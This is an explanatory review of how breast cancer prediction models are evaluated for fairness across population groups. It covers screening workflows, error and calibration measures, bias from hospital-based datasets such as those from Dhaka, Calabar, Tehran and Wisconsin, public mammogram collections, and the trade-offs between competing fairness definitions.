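# Fairness and population representativeness in breast cancer prediction models trained on regional hospital data

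## What breast cancer prediction models do and how their accuracy is measured

Breast cancer prediction models are computer programs that use a woman's records, images or tissue to estimate whether she has breast cancer or is likely to develop it. Developers train each model on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, called the training data. They use the records available to them, often from one hospital, region or country, and then propose the model for women elsewhere.

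A model trained on mammograms (breast X-rays) from one city hospital may later be used by a screening service in another country. The women there may be older, have denser breasts, belong to different ethnic groups and be scanned on a different make of X-ray machine. The model will make mistakes in both places. Whether it misses cancers and raises false alarms equally often among both sets of women, and among the smaller groups within each, depends on the model's task, which mistakes are counted and how a hospital decides which group a woman belongs to.

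### Four tasks

The simplest models classify a lump that a doctor has already found. The input is a row of numbers, such as the woman's age, blood results, or the size and outline of cell nuclei in a needle sample. The output is "benign" or "malignant", usually with a score. Doctors then decide whether to operate or take more tissue.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that reads mammograms to look for cancer in women without symptoms. The system takes the four standard images, two of each breast, gives a decision for the woman and for each breast, and marks suspicious regions. If the service accepts a positive decision, it calls the woman back for further tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial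 intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, ran the same system on mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They had to leave out 8.7% of the women because they had implants, more or fewer than four images, or images that needed retaking.

Risk models estimate the probability that a woman will develop breast cancer over the next one to five years. The estimate can be high even if her current mammogram is clear. The input may be the mammogram itself, a questionnaire about family history and earlier biopsies, a set of genetic variants, or a combination of these. Doctors can use the estimate to decide how soon she should come back, whether she also needs an MRI scan, or whether to discuss preventive drugs.

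Other models analyse tissue slides or MRI scans. A slide model uses a digital image of stained tissue from a biopsy or an operation to estimate whether cancer is present, how aggressive it looks or how likely it is to return. These estimates can inform treatment. An MRI model typically uses scans of women who are at high risk or already diagnosed to estimate whether a tumour is present or whether chemotherapy is shrinking it.

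The share of women who have cancer differs greatly between these jobs. A large share of women with a lump that worries a doctor have cancer. In British screening, fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of it, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Accuracy measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the other.

### How a screening programme reads a mammogram

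In the United States one reader usually examines each mammogram, while most other countries with screening programmes use two. England's official guidance, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), requires double reading, and the programme invites women every three years from age 50 up to their 71st birthday.

Each reader decides whether to recall the woman to an assessment clinic. If neither wants a recall, she gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides. If both want a recall, some sites send her straight to the clinic and others arbitrate these cases too, according to *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025). NHS software makes blind second reading optional, so a study that compares a model with "the second reader" may be comparing it with someone who had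 seen the first reader's opinion.

Arbitration can only remove recalls, since it starts from cases that a reader has already flagged. In the two London centres, Warren and colleagues found that arbitration of the human readers' recalls raised specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers do not flag, from 91.3% to 96.5%. It lowered sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom they flag, from 55.7% to 48.0%.

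A model can be used at several points in this process. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) distinguishes a model that replaces the second reader, a model that sorts cases by risk (triage), and an overlay that shows its marks to both readers. Sweden's MASAI trial combined triage with marking. According to Lund University, each mammogram went to one or two radiologists depending on its risk score, and the system also marked suspicious findings for them. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers looked again at cases that the model flagged but the human readers had decided not to recall.

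Britain is now comparing such arrangements in a trial called EDITH, which began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The trial's page, the University of Warwick's *EDITH*, describes three arms for a planned 660,000 women: standard double reading, a model that checks for cancers after the human reader, and a model that first labels each case high or low risk. Humans make the final decision in all three. A model's accuracy on its own is therefore a different measure from its accuracy when used with human readers, and a model that is fair by one measure may not be fair by the other.

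An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screen is due. England's guidance, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), gives about 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened, compared with about 9 cancers found at screening. In roughly 80% of interval cancers, the earlier mammogram shows no sign of cancer. In 13%, it shows very subtle changes that most mammogram readers would have passed over. In the remaining 7%, or about one woman in every 5,000 screened, most readers would have caught the cancer.

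The definition of interval cancer varies with the screening schedule. England counts invasive cancers within 36 months of a screen. In the main MASAI paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) count cancers between two rounds or within two years of the last one. A longer gap gives more cancers time to appear, so raw interval cancer rates from countries with different gaps are not directly comparable.

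### Counting the errors

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which a score counts as a flag. The table shows the same model's results at two operating points for 1,000 screened women, 8 of whom have cancer. The numbers are invented but realistic in size, and every flag is assumed to lead to a recall.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
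|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, flagged | 6 | 7 |
| Women with cancer, missed | 2 | 1 |
| Women without cancer, flagged | 44 | 93 |
| Women without cancer, not flagged | 948 | 899 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 8 = 75% | 7 of 8 = 87.5% |
| Specificity | 948 of 992 = 95.6% | 899 of 992 = 90.6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 6 of 50 = 12% | 7 of 100 = 7% |
| Recall rate | 50 of 1,000 = 5% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
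| Cancer detection rate | 6 per 1,000 | 7 per 1,000 |

The lower threshold finds one more cancer but sends 49 more healthy women for tests. Specificity drops by only five points, while false alarms more than double. Kelly and colleagues warn about this and suggest looking at false-positive rates as well. Sensitivity is also fragile in a small group. With the 8 cancers in the table, a single extra miss lowers it by 12.5 points.

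Sensitivity depends heavily on which women are counted as having cancer. Women with normal results aren't usually biopsied, so researchers follow them to see whether cancer is found later. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.913 when they counted only cancers found at the screening visit. For the same system and images, sensitivity was 0.541 when they followed the women for 39 months and added interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. Many of the added cancers may not have been visible at the first screening. Comparing one group's short-follow-up sensitivity with another group's long-follow-up sensitivity can therefore suggest a disparity that doesn't exist.

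PPV, the share of flagged women who have cancer, depends on how common cancer is. With the higher threshold's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, PPV would fall from 12% to about 6% if only 4 women in 1,000 had cancer, and would be about 88% in a lump clinic where 300 in 1,000 had it. A model can therefore have a lower PPV in one population than in another even if it separates sick women from healthy ones equally well in both.

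The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the 8 women with cancer with each of the 992 without gives 7,936 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher score, with ties counting half. If that happens in 7,142 pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. The C-index is the equivalent for risk models, where timing matters. Among pairs in which one woman is known to have developed cancer sooner, it is the share in which the model gave her the higher risk. It leaves out pairs whose order is unknown, for instance because one woman moved away after a year.

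Both measures depend only on how the model ranks women. Halving every woman's score leaves the AUC unchanged, although any fixed threshold will then flag fewer women. Calibration measures how well predicted risks match the number of cancers that occur. If the predicted risks of 1,000 women add up to 10 expected cancers and 8 occur, the ratio of observed to expected cancers (O/E) is 0.8 and the model overestimates risk. An overall ratio of 1 can still hide errors within groups. If 4 cancers are expected in each of two groups of 500 women, and 6 occur in the first and 2 in the second, the overall O/E is 1, but the model underestimates risk in the first group and predicts twice as many cancers as occur in the second.

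How much calibration matters depends on the task. A mammogram score only has to put the right women above the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their system's score was not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease. But a woman deciding whether to take a preventive drug based on a model's 5% risk estimate needs that estimate to be accurate.

### What the errors cost

When screening misses a cancer, treatment is delayed. In England the next invitation comes three years later, and the tumour can grow until then unless a symptom takes the woman to a doctor sooner. Screening is based on the premise that earlier treatment works better, and the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) cites more effective treatment and fewer interval cancers (those found between screens) as reasons to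 increase sensitivity. The size of the harm is hard to estimate. The trade publication Femtech Insider reports higher mortality for interval cancers than for screen-detected ones, but fast-growing tumours are more likely to surface between screens, so that gap probably overstates the harm caused by an avoidable miss.

A false alarm harms a woman less than a missed cancer does, but false alarms are far more common. At the table's higher threshold, there are 44 false alarms and 2 missed cancers. A woman with a false alarm gets a letter, has more imaging and possibly a needle biopsy, and waits for the result. The German study lists anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary invasive procedures as harms. Under England's image-reading guidance, image readers should limit referrals and biopsies of healthy women for the same reasons.

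A model can lead to late diagnoses in one group of women and needless biopsies in another. The workflow determines how many of these errors harm patients, since a human second reader may catch a cancer that the model missed, and arbitration may overrule a false alarm.

### Whom a group label covers

Researchers sort women into subgroups to check whether a model's errors fall equally, but the subgroup labels are less reliable than the error calculations. Race usually means a grouping by physical appearance that an observer assigns or the woman reports herself. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, national origin and language. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* (2026) treats both as social categories and notes that similar people may be classified differently in different societies. Genetic ancestry refers to the populations a woman's biological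 ancestors came from, which researchers infer from markers in her genome. Country indicates where a woman had her mammogram, and so how often she is screened, on what equipment and how many readers examine each mammogram, but it is a poor guide to her descent.

Race labels in hospital records don't perfectly match genetic ancestry. Hall, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Administratively-Assigned Ancestry for Diverse Populations*, compared the race in an American hospital's records with groups derived from 220 genetic markers. Agreement was strong overall, with a kappa of 0.872 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), but weaker for Hispanic and East Asian patients. Even a correct label can cover a wide range of ancestry. Mersha and Abebe (2015), in *Self-reported race/ethnicity in the age of genomic research*, point out that people who identify as African American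 vary widely in how much African and European ancestry they have.

Hospitals mostly record race or ethnicity, seldom ancestry, and how they collect this information varies. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, recommend that patients report it themselves. There is no worldwide list of categories, as *Ethnic disparities in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2025) notes, and in studies of pregnant women a substantial proportion could not describe themselves with the options offered. The NHS's standard codes put Chinese women under "other ethnic groups", while the US census counts them as Asian, so "Asian" does not cover all the same groups of women in British and American studies.

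Other subgroup features come from elsewhere in the record. Kelly and colleagues derived each woman's level of deprivation from her postcode and used software to estimate breast density from images taken on one manufacturer's machines. For ethnicity they relied on routine screening records, which they describe as inconsistent or incomplete. At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, ethnicity was unspecified for 5.0% of women at one and 10.2% at the other. Researchers can't include these women when they calculate a model's sensitivity for each ethnic group.

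## Who is in the hospital data

Staff at the two London centres did not record some women's ethnicity. Smaller datasets often have no field for ethnicity, and many include patients from only one hospital. Most research on tabular models reuses a few old public datasets, so groups in Bangladesh, Nigeria and Iran have started to publish models trained on data from local patients.

### 500 women in Dhaka

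*Predictive modeling for breast cancer classification in the context of Bangladeshi patients* (Islam, Sheakh and colleagues, 2024) uses models trained on data from 500 patients of Dhaka Medical College Hospital, a government hospital. The women were 22 to 55 years old; 254 had benign tumours and 246 had cancer. The inputs were each woman's age and five measurements that hospital experts took from an image of her tumour cells: average radius, texture, perimeter, area and smoothness.

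The researchers trained their models on 80% of the women and tested them on the other 100. The best of five methods was XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors the earlier ones left. It classified 97% of the test women correctly. A random forest, which combines the votes of many separately grown trees, got 96%, and the simplest method, a single decision tree, got 91%.

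A different 100 women from the same hospital would have given a somewhat different score. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of women and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 97 correct out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.9892 ± 0.0386) / 1.0384, or about 91.5% to 99%. XGBoost and the random forest differ by one correctly classified woman. Sensitivity is even less certain, because only about 49 of the test women would have had cancer. If the model found 47 of them, the interval runs from 86% to 99%.

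The published figures also contradict one another. Islam and colleagues give XGBoost a PPV of 0.94, a sensitivity of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.96 (they call the first two precision and recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two:

F1 = 2 × 0.94 × 0.95 / (0.94 + 0.95) = 0.945

The reported F1 of 0.96 is impossible, because a mean cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, here a PPV of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.95. Rounding can't explain the gap, since the largest values that round to 0.94 and 0.95 still give an F1 just under 0.95. The error remains in the results table and conclusion of the version that *Scientific Reports* published. The reported accuracy of 97% is also inconsistent with the PPV and sensitivity. With about 49 cancers in the test set, a sensitivity of 0.95 means two or three missed cancers and a PPV of 0.94 means three false alarms, for a total of five or six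 errors, but an accuracy of 97% means at most three.

The researchers also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Each test set has 50 of the 500 women, so every score should be a multiple of 2%, yet the first XGBoost score is 97.24%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such a number, but the researchers don't mention any. Outsiders can't easily settle these questions, because the data are available only on request.

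Even if the 97% is right, it says nothing about several things a hospital would want to know:

- **Subgroups.** Islam and colleagues give no separate results by age or any other feature. They could have split the test women by age, but four age bands would have held about 12 cancers each, and one extra miss in a band would have lowered its sensitivity by 8 points.
- **Other hospitals.** Every test woman came from the hospital that supplied the training data. The authors acknowledge the limited size and diversity of their data and plan to collect more in Bangladesh and the United States.
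- **Older women.** The data stop at 55, well short of the upper age limit for screening in England.
- **Clinics with fewer cancers.** In Dhaka, 49% of the women had cancer, far more than in screening. The model needs measurements of tumour cells, so nobody would run it on women without a lump, but the balance varies between lump clinics too. With a sensitivity of 95% and three false alarms among 51 benign cases, the PPV is 94% in Dhaka. It would be about 64% in a clinic where one lump in ten was malignant.

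### Calabar, Tehran and Wisconsin

The *UCTH Breast Cancer Dataset* (2023) holds 213 patients from the cancer registry of the University of Calabar Teaching Hospital in southern Nigeria. Its page gives the collection period as 24 months, but the dates listed, January 2019 to August 2021, span 32 months. *Machine Learning‑Based Analysis of Breast Cancer Data* (Omini and Concord, 2026) uses the same dataset and gives the end date as August 2021 in one place and August 2024 in others, while its plot of the records by year has entries only for 2019 and 2020. The dates matter because the Covid-19 pandemic may have changed who came to the hospital in 2020.

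Results from these 213 patients vary from paper to paper. In *Detection of breast cancer using machine learning and explainable artificial intelligence*, Arravalli, Chadaga and colleagues (2025) report a best F1 of 84%, with a random forest. Omini and Concord report an accuracy above 90% with the same method. F1 and accuracy are different measures, and the test sets had only roughly 60 and 41 women, so chance could account for much of the difference.

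Both groups also gave the model data on whether the disease had spread to the lymph nodes or other organs. Benign tumours do not spread, so a doctor who has recorded a metastasis already knows the diagnosis. Some of the reported accuracy therefore comes from information that a doctor would not have before the diagnosis.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Breast Cancer in Women* (Allahqoli, Behzadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 932 breast cancer patients from hospitals and cancer centres in Tehran with 1,000 healthy women, in a sample aged 25 to 75. The original survey team had drawn the healthy women from the general population in proportion to the size of each urban region. A random forest separated the two groups with 99% accuracy, using answers about family history, reproduction, diet and earlier tests.

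The Tehran result is surprisingly high for a questionnaire. *Understanding Cancer Risk Among Bangladeshi Women*, a 2025 case-control study at Bangladesh's national cancer hospital, used interviews with 486 patients and 443 women without cancer, and its best model had an F1 of 0.75. The two studies asked different questions, but the way the Tehran team found its two groups probably explains part of the difference. The Tehran patients were eight years older on average than the healthy women (50.4 against 42.2). Among the patients, 3.4% had no insurance, compared with 10.7% of the healthy women, and 14.9% belonged to the upper or upper middle class, compared with 7.8%.

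Coffee drinking scored as high as a BRCA mutation (an inherited fault that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer) for telling the groups apart. How often a woman ate eggs, where she lived and whether her native language was Persian also ranked among the top twelve variables. Such differences can help a model identify women recruited at a hospital, whether or not they predict cancer. Allahqoli and colleagues did not test the model on outside patients. They warn that the share of cancers in their data is not the true prevalence, and that the model is meant for classification, not for estimating risk.

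Many of these papers use an American dataset, the Wisconsin diagnostic dataset, as a benchmark. It contains 569 needle samples, 212 malignant and 357 benign, that William Wolberg collected at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals. Each sample has 30 measurements of cell nuclei. According to the documentation quoted in *FanFAIR*, a 2025 paper on a tool for assessing the fairness of datasets, samples arrived periodically as Wolberg reported his clinical cases. The documentation has nothing on consent. The dataset has no demographic variables, not even age, so nobody can use it to compare accuracy between groups of women.

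The dataset is still a standard benchmark. Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026) used it in *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, a paper aimed at hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. They chose it partly because doctors there commonly use needle samples. Their best models reached an AUC of 0.996. They acknowledge that laboratories elsewhere may prepare, stain and digitise samples differently, and they say their most important next step is to test the models on samples from such laboratories.

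One of the study's results appears to be reversed. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a sample according to the most similar known samples, is reported to have perfect sensitivity and three false positives. The test set had 42 cancers and 72 benign samples, so the PPV should be 42/45, or 93.3%. The reported figure is 96.0%, which is 72/75. The numbers fit only if the software treated "benign" as the positive result. In that case, the method recognised every benign tumour but called 3 of the 42 cancers benign, which is more dangerous than a false positive.

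### Hospital patients and the women around them

Every patient in the Calabar data, and every woman with cancer in the Tehran data, had already reached a hospital or cancer centre. Researchers call this hospital-based sampling. Population-based sampling starts from a list of all the women in an area, such as a screening programme's invitation list, and includes all of them or a random sample. The two methods can produce very different datasets from the same city.

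Referral affects which women are in the hospital data. In an invented example, 1,000 women go to local clinics with a lump, and 100 of them have cancer. The clinics reassure 600 women whose lumps are plainly harmless and send the other 400 to a teaching hospital. If a model wrongly flags 2% of the plainly harmless lumps and 15% of the other benign ones, its specificity is 93.7% across all 900 women without cancer but only 85% among the 300 who reach the hospital. A model can therefore have lower specificity on hospital data than it would in local clinics. A model trained only on the hospital's data would also have no plainly harmless lumps in its training set.

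Fees and insurance also affect which women appear in hospital data. Logan, Kennedy and Catchpoole (2023) report in *A review of the machine learning datasets in mammography* that only 22 countries can offer government-subsidised screening. Elsewhere, a woman may have to pay for a mammogram herself or wait until she has symptoms. In Tehran, the lower share of uninsured women among the patients could mean that uninsured women with cancer were less likely to reach the participating centres. It could also reflect the patients' greater age, or women taking out insurance after they fell ill. The published comparison can't separate these explanations.

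Stage at presentation, or how far the cancer has advanced when a doctor first sees it, also differs. Omini and Concord attribute late diagnosis in Nigeria to a lack of screening, low awareness, poor diagnostic facilities and delays in seeking care. In the Calabar data, Arravalli and colleagues found that tumours averaged 6.3 cm in women with cancer and 2.7 cm in those without. Standard staging puts any tumour over 5 cm in its largest size class. A model that uses such data is trained on few of the small cancers that screening is meant to find.

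Small tumours dominate the data largely because it includes 117 women with benign tumours. Omini and Concord conclude from this pattern that most patients came to hospital early, but their separate plot of tumour sizes for women with cancer peaks between 5 and 6 cm.

Screening data also have gaps. They leave out women who ignore the invitation, and researchers may exclude others whose images a model can't process, as in the London study. But a screening service has a record of how many women it invited, so it can count those who didn't come, which a hospital usually can't do.

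### Public mammogram collections

Developers of image models face similar problems with the mammogram collections they can download or apply for. The figures below come mostly from *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026). The figures for EMBED, a dataset from Emory University in Atlanta, come from *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* and cover its public release. "Not listed" means that ethnicity is missing from the comparison tables of both Mohideen and colleagues and Logan and colleagues, but the dataset's holder may still have that information.

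| Collection | Country | Patients | Images | Format | Ethnicity recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAS | UK | 161 | 322 | Film | Not listed |
| DDSM | US | 2,620 | 10,480 | Film | Not listed |
| CBIS-DDSM (a cleaned-up part of DDSM) | US | 1,566 | 3,103 | Film | Not listed |
| INbreast | Portugal | 115 | 410 | Digital | Not listed |
| VinDr-Mammo | Vietnam | 5,000 | 20,000 | Digital | Not listed; all patients Vietnamese |
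| CMMD | China | 1,775 | 3,712 | Digital | Not listed; all patients Chinese |
| CSAW-M | Sweden | 10,020 | 10,020 | Digital | Not listed |
| OMI-DB | UK | 17,282 | Over 100,000 | Digital | Not listed |
| DMID | India | Not given | 510 | Digital | Not listed |
| EMBED (public release) | US | 23,264 | 364,791 | Digital | Yes, race and ethnicity |

Some published counts for these datasets are inconsistent. For DDSM, Logan and colleagues report 2,890 cases and 11,560 images, but the cases in their four diagnostic categories add up to 2,620. For CMMD, they report 3,728 images, while *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system* reports 5,202. Mohideen and colleagues group DMID with collections of tens of thousands of images, although their table lists 510 images for it.

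Several of the older collections consist of scanned film, while modern screening is largely digital. DDSM's film came from four American hospitals, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Semantic Labeling for 2D Mammography*, and INbreast's digital images came from a single centre in Porto. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, compared the information in nine mammogram collections and marked ethnicity as available in only two. They argue that developers also need to know each woman's age, breast density, compressed breast thickness and use of hormone replacement therapy, and which machine and image-processing software were used. All of these can change how a mammogram looks.

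These collections often differ in both the population and the machines used. All the EMBED images come from Hologic machines, according to *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*. All the INbreast images come from one Siemens system, and the Chinese images in CMMD come from GE and Siemens machines. If a model trained on EMBED does badly on CMMD, the cause could be differences in the women, the machines or both.

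The share of women with cancer varies even more. In CMMD, every patient had a biopsy, and 1,296 of the 1,775 (73%) had cancer. In EMBED, *Mammo-AGE* counted 553 examinations followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year among 58,983 (0.9%), close to the rate in a screening programme. About 35% of DDSM cases are malignant. VinDr-Mammo has radiologists' suspicion scores instead of biopsy results, so *Mammo-AGE* treated the 85 examinations with the highest score as cancers. The ages, 17 to 87 in CMMD and 14 to 88 in VinDr-Mammo, are also those of hospital patients, since screening programmes don't invite teenagers.

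### Three meanings of "representative"

"Representative" can mean that a dataset matches the women on whom a hospital will use the model, includes every group of women, or contains enough cancers in each group. A dataset can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

A dataset matches the population a model will be used on if it has roughly the same cancer rate and mix of ages, ethnic groups, breast densities and machines. Data from Vietnamese hospital patients may match another hospital in Hanoi well but a British screening service badly. A dataset can also match on one feature but not another. CMMD consists of Chinese women, but its 73% cancer rate is far higher than that of a Chinese screening programme.

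Coverage means every group is present in some number. EMBED's creators at Emory built it because public imaging datasets lacked diversity, and the full version holds nearly 116,000 patients, according to *Big Data in Oncology Nursing Research*. In the public release, 42% of the patients are Black and 39% are White. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* adds that the dataset includes self-reported race and ethnicity as well as insurance status, all from health records. EMBED has much better coverage than older collections, but its share of Black women is far higher than that of the United States. All its patients went to four hospital sites in one city. Some women have no usable race or ethnicity label, since the categories include "Not Recorded" and "Patient Declines".

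A group can be in the data and still have too few cancers to train or test a model. Huang, Wang and Xu, in *Investigating the Fairness of Deep Learning Models in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, selected 7,475 EMBED images from women with a biopsy result of cancer or a benign finding. Of these, 3,955 came from Black women, 2,959 from White women and 561 from all other racial groups. Only 222 came from Hispanic women, and 71 of those were malignant. (The paper's discussion gives 222 as the number of malignant images in the whole selection, but the correct total is 1,716.) The researchers kept 30% of the images for testing, which leaves about 21 malignant images from Hispanic women. Missing one of these images would lower the measured sensitivity for Hispanic women by almost 5 percentage points. The images probably come from an even smaller number of women, because one woman can contribute several.

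The number of cancers a test needs follows from the width of the confidence interval. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 points either way, a researcher needs roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 cancers

in each group. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screened women, that takes about 30,750 women per group. To get within 10 points, 62 cancers and about 7,750 women are enough. If the 553 cancers in EMBED were spread across groups in the same proportions as its patients, there would be about 232 among Black women and 216 among White women. All the remaining women together, including those with no recorded race, would have about 105.

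A dataset that matches its population perfectly will often have too few cancers in its smaller groups. In a screening sample of 100,000 women, a group that makes up 2% has 2,000 women and about 16 cancers. Researchers can deliberately include more women from that group, and a total of 7,750 would give about 62 cancers. The sample would then no longer match the population, and an average over everyone in it would count the small group too heavily. Researchers can correct this by calculating results for each group separately and weighting each group by its true share of the population, which is 2% for the small group here.

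## Ways to define and measure equal performance

If each group includes enough cancers, researchers can calculate a model's results for each group separately, but they still have to choose which results should match. For example, a model can find the same share of cancers in two groups of women but flag twice as many healthy women for tests per cancer found in one group as in the other.

### Six definitions

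In the formulas below, P is a probability and the vertical line means "among". A is a woman's group, Y = 1 means she has cancer, F = 1 means the model flags her, and S is her score.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of women in groups a and b:

P(F = 1 | A = a) = P(F = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two reasons to reject demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same percentage of women in each group. A model could flag the right women in one group and the wrong women in the other, and still pass if the percentages matched. A perfect model would fail whenever cancer was more common in one group. According to *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, demographic parity has some use where the recorded outcomes are biased, since it is the only one of the six definitions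 that doesn't rely on them.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues propose instead, means equal sensitivity:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) uses the example of a disease detector with a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 60% in another. The detector misses 40% of sick people in the second group, four times the 10% it misses in the first.

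Equalized odds adds the condition that the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, must also match:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, measures unequal performance between groups as the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. This number can mislead in screening because it treats equal gaps in the two rates as equivalent. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a 5-percentage-point gap in sensitivity means one more missed cancer per 4,000 women, while the same gap in false positive rate means about 200 more false alarms.

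Predictive parity means equal PPV, so that a flag is equally likely to be right in each group:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A = b)

Calibration within groups applies to every score, not only to flags. Among women in any group whose predicted risk is 3%, 3% should develop cancer:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

The O/E ratio for each group is a first check. A common finer measure is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between predicted and observed risk across bins of women with similar predicted risk. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for subgroup analysis, that this error depends on sample size. A small group can therefore look worse calibrated than a large one when the model is equally well calibrated for both. Roy and colleagues also report the bin with the largest gap, because an average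 can hide a range of risk where the predictions are badly wrong.

The AUC gap is the difference between two groups' AUCs:

|AUC(a) − AUC(b)|

Each AUC uses only pairs of women from the same group. Evaluating risk models requires an equivalent that accounts for timing, and *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) proposes calculating a C-index for each group.

### Matching the definition to the task

Roy and colleagues choose a measure by considering who reads the score, what they do next and how much harm each kind of error causes. For hospital sepsis alerts, where an hour's delay can be fatal, they prioritize the rate of missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms. The same reasoning suits cancer screening, where a missed cancer is the more harmful error. Equal opportunity, meaning equal sensitivity across groups, is therefore the main measure, but false positive rates are needed too because a model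 could reach equal sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* similarly compares missed disease between groups for chest X-ray models that hospitals might use for screening or triage.

In a lump clinic, where cancer is common, a missed cancer may leave a woman untreated and a false alarm may lead to surgery. Equalized odds suits this setting better because it requires both error rates to be equal across groups. Positive predictive value (PPV) matters too, since a surgeon needs to know whether a "malignant" result is as reliable for one group of patients as for another.

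For risk prediction, calibration within groups matters most, because women and doctors act on the predicted risk. Suppose a service offers MRI scans to women whose predicted risk is above 3%, and the model predicts only two-thirds of the true risk for women in one group. A woman in that group with a true risk of 4% gets a prediction of 2.7% and no scan. The C-index can still be identical in both groups, so comparing it would not reveal this error.

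Treatment complicates the calibration check. If women with high predictions take a preventive drug, fewer of them develop cancer and the model appears to overestimate risk. This apparent overestimate is larger in a group whose doctors prescribe the drug more often. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) estimates what would have happened without treatment and compares the predictions with that estimate.

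Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all depend on knowing who had cancer. If a screening service records a smaller share of the interval cancers in one group, perhaps because those women go to other hospitals, it will overestimate sensitivity for that group.

In some countries researchers can't compare ethnic groups. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, note that Danish law prohibits or tightly restricts collecting data on race and ethnicity. They describe individual fairness as one alternative, where similar patients should get similar predictions. It needs no group labels, but someone has to decide what makes two patients similar.

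### Why the definitions conflict

The table shows a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups. Cancer is twice as common in the first group. All figures are averages per 1,000 women.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 8 | 4 |
| Cancers flagged | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| False alarms | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Share of all women flagged | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| PPV | 12% | 6% |
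| False alarms per cancer found | 7.3 | 14.6 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, and comes close to demographic parity. It fails predictive parity by a factor of two.

No choice of threshold can fix this without creating another gap. Let p be the share of women with cancer. Among N women, pN have cancer and the model flags pN × sensitivity of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N healthy women gives the false positive rate (FPR):

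FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation to show that if two groups have equal PPV but different prevalence, their false positive rates and sensitivities cannot both be equal. The exception is a model with no false positives, which has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group.

In the example, raising group 2's PPV to 12% at the same sensitivity would require cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 2.5%. A higher threshold for group 2 would reduce false positives, but it would normally miss more cancers as well. If the false positive rate stayed at 5%, a PPV of 12% would require a sensitivity of 171%, which is impossible.

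Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, women with cancer have the same average score in both groups, and women without cancer have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the two groups have the same prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

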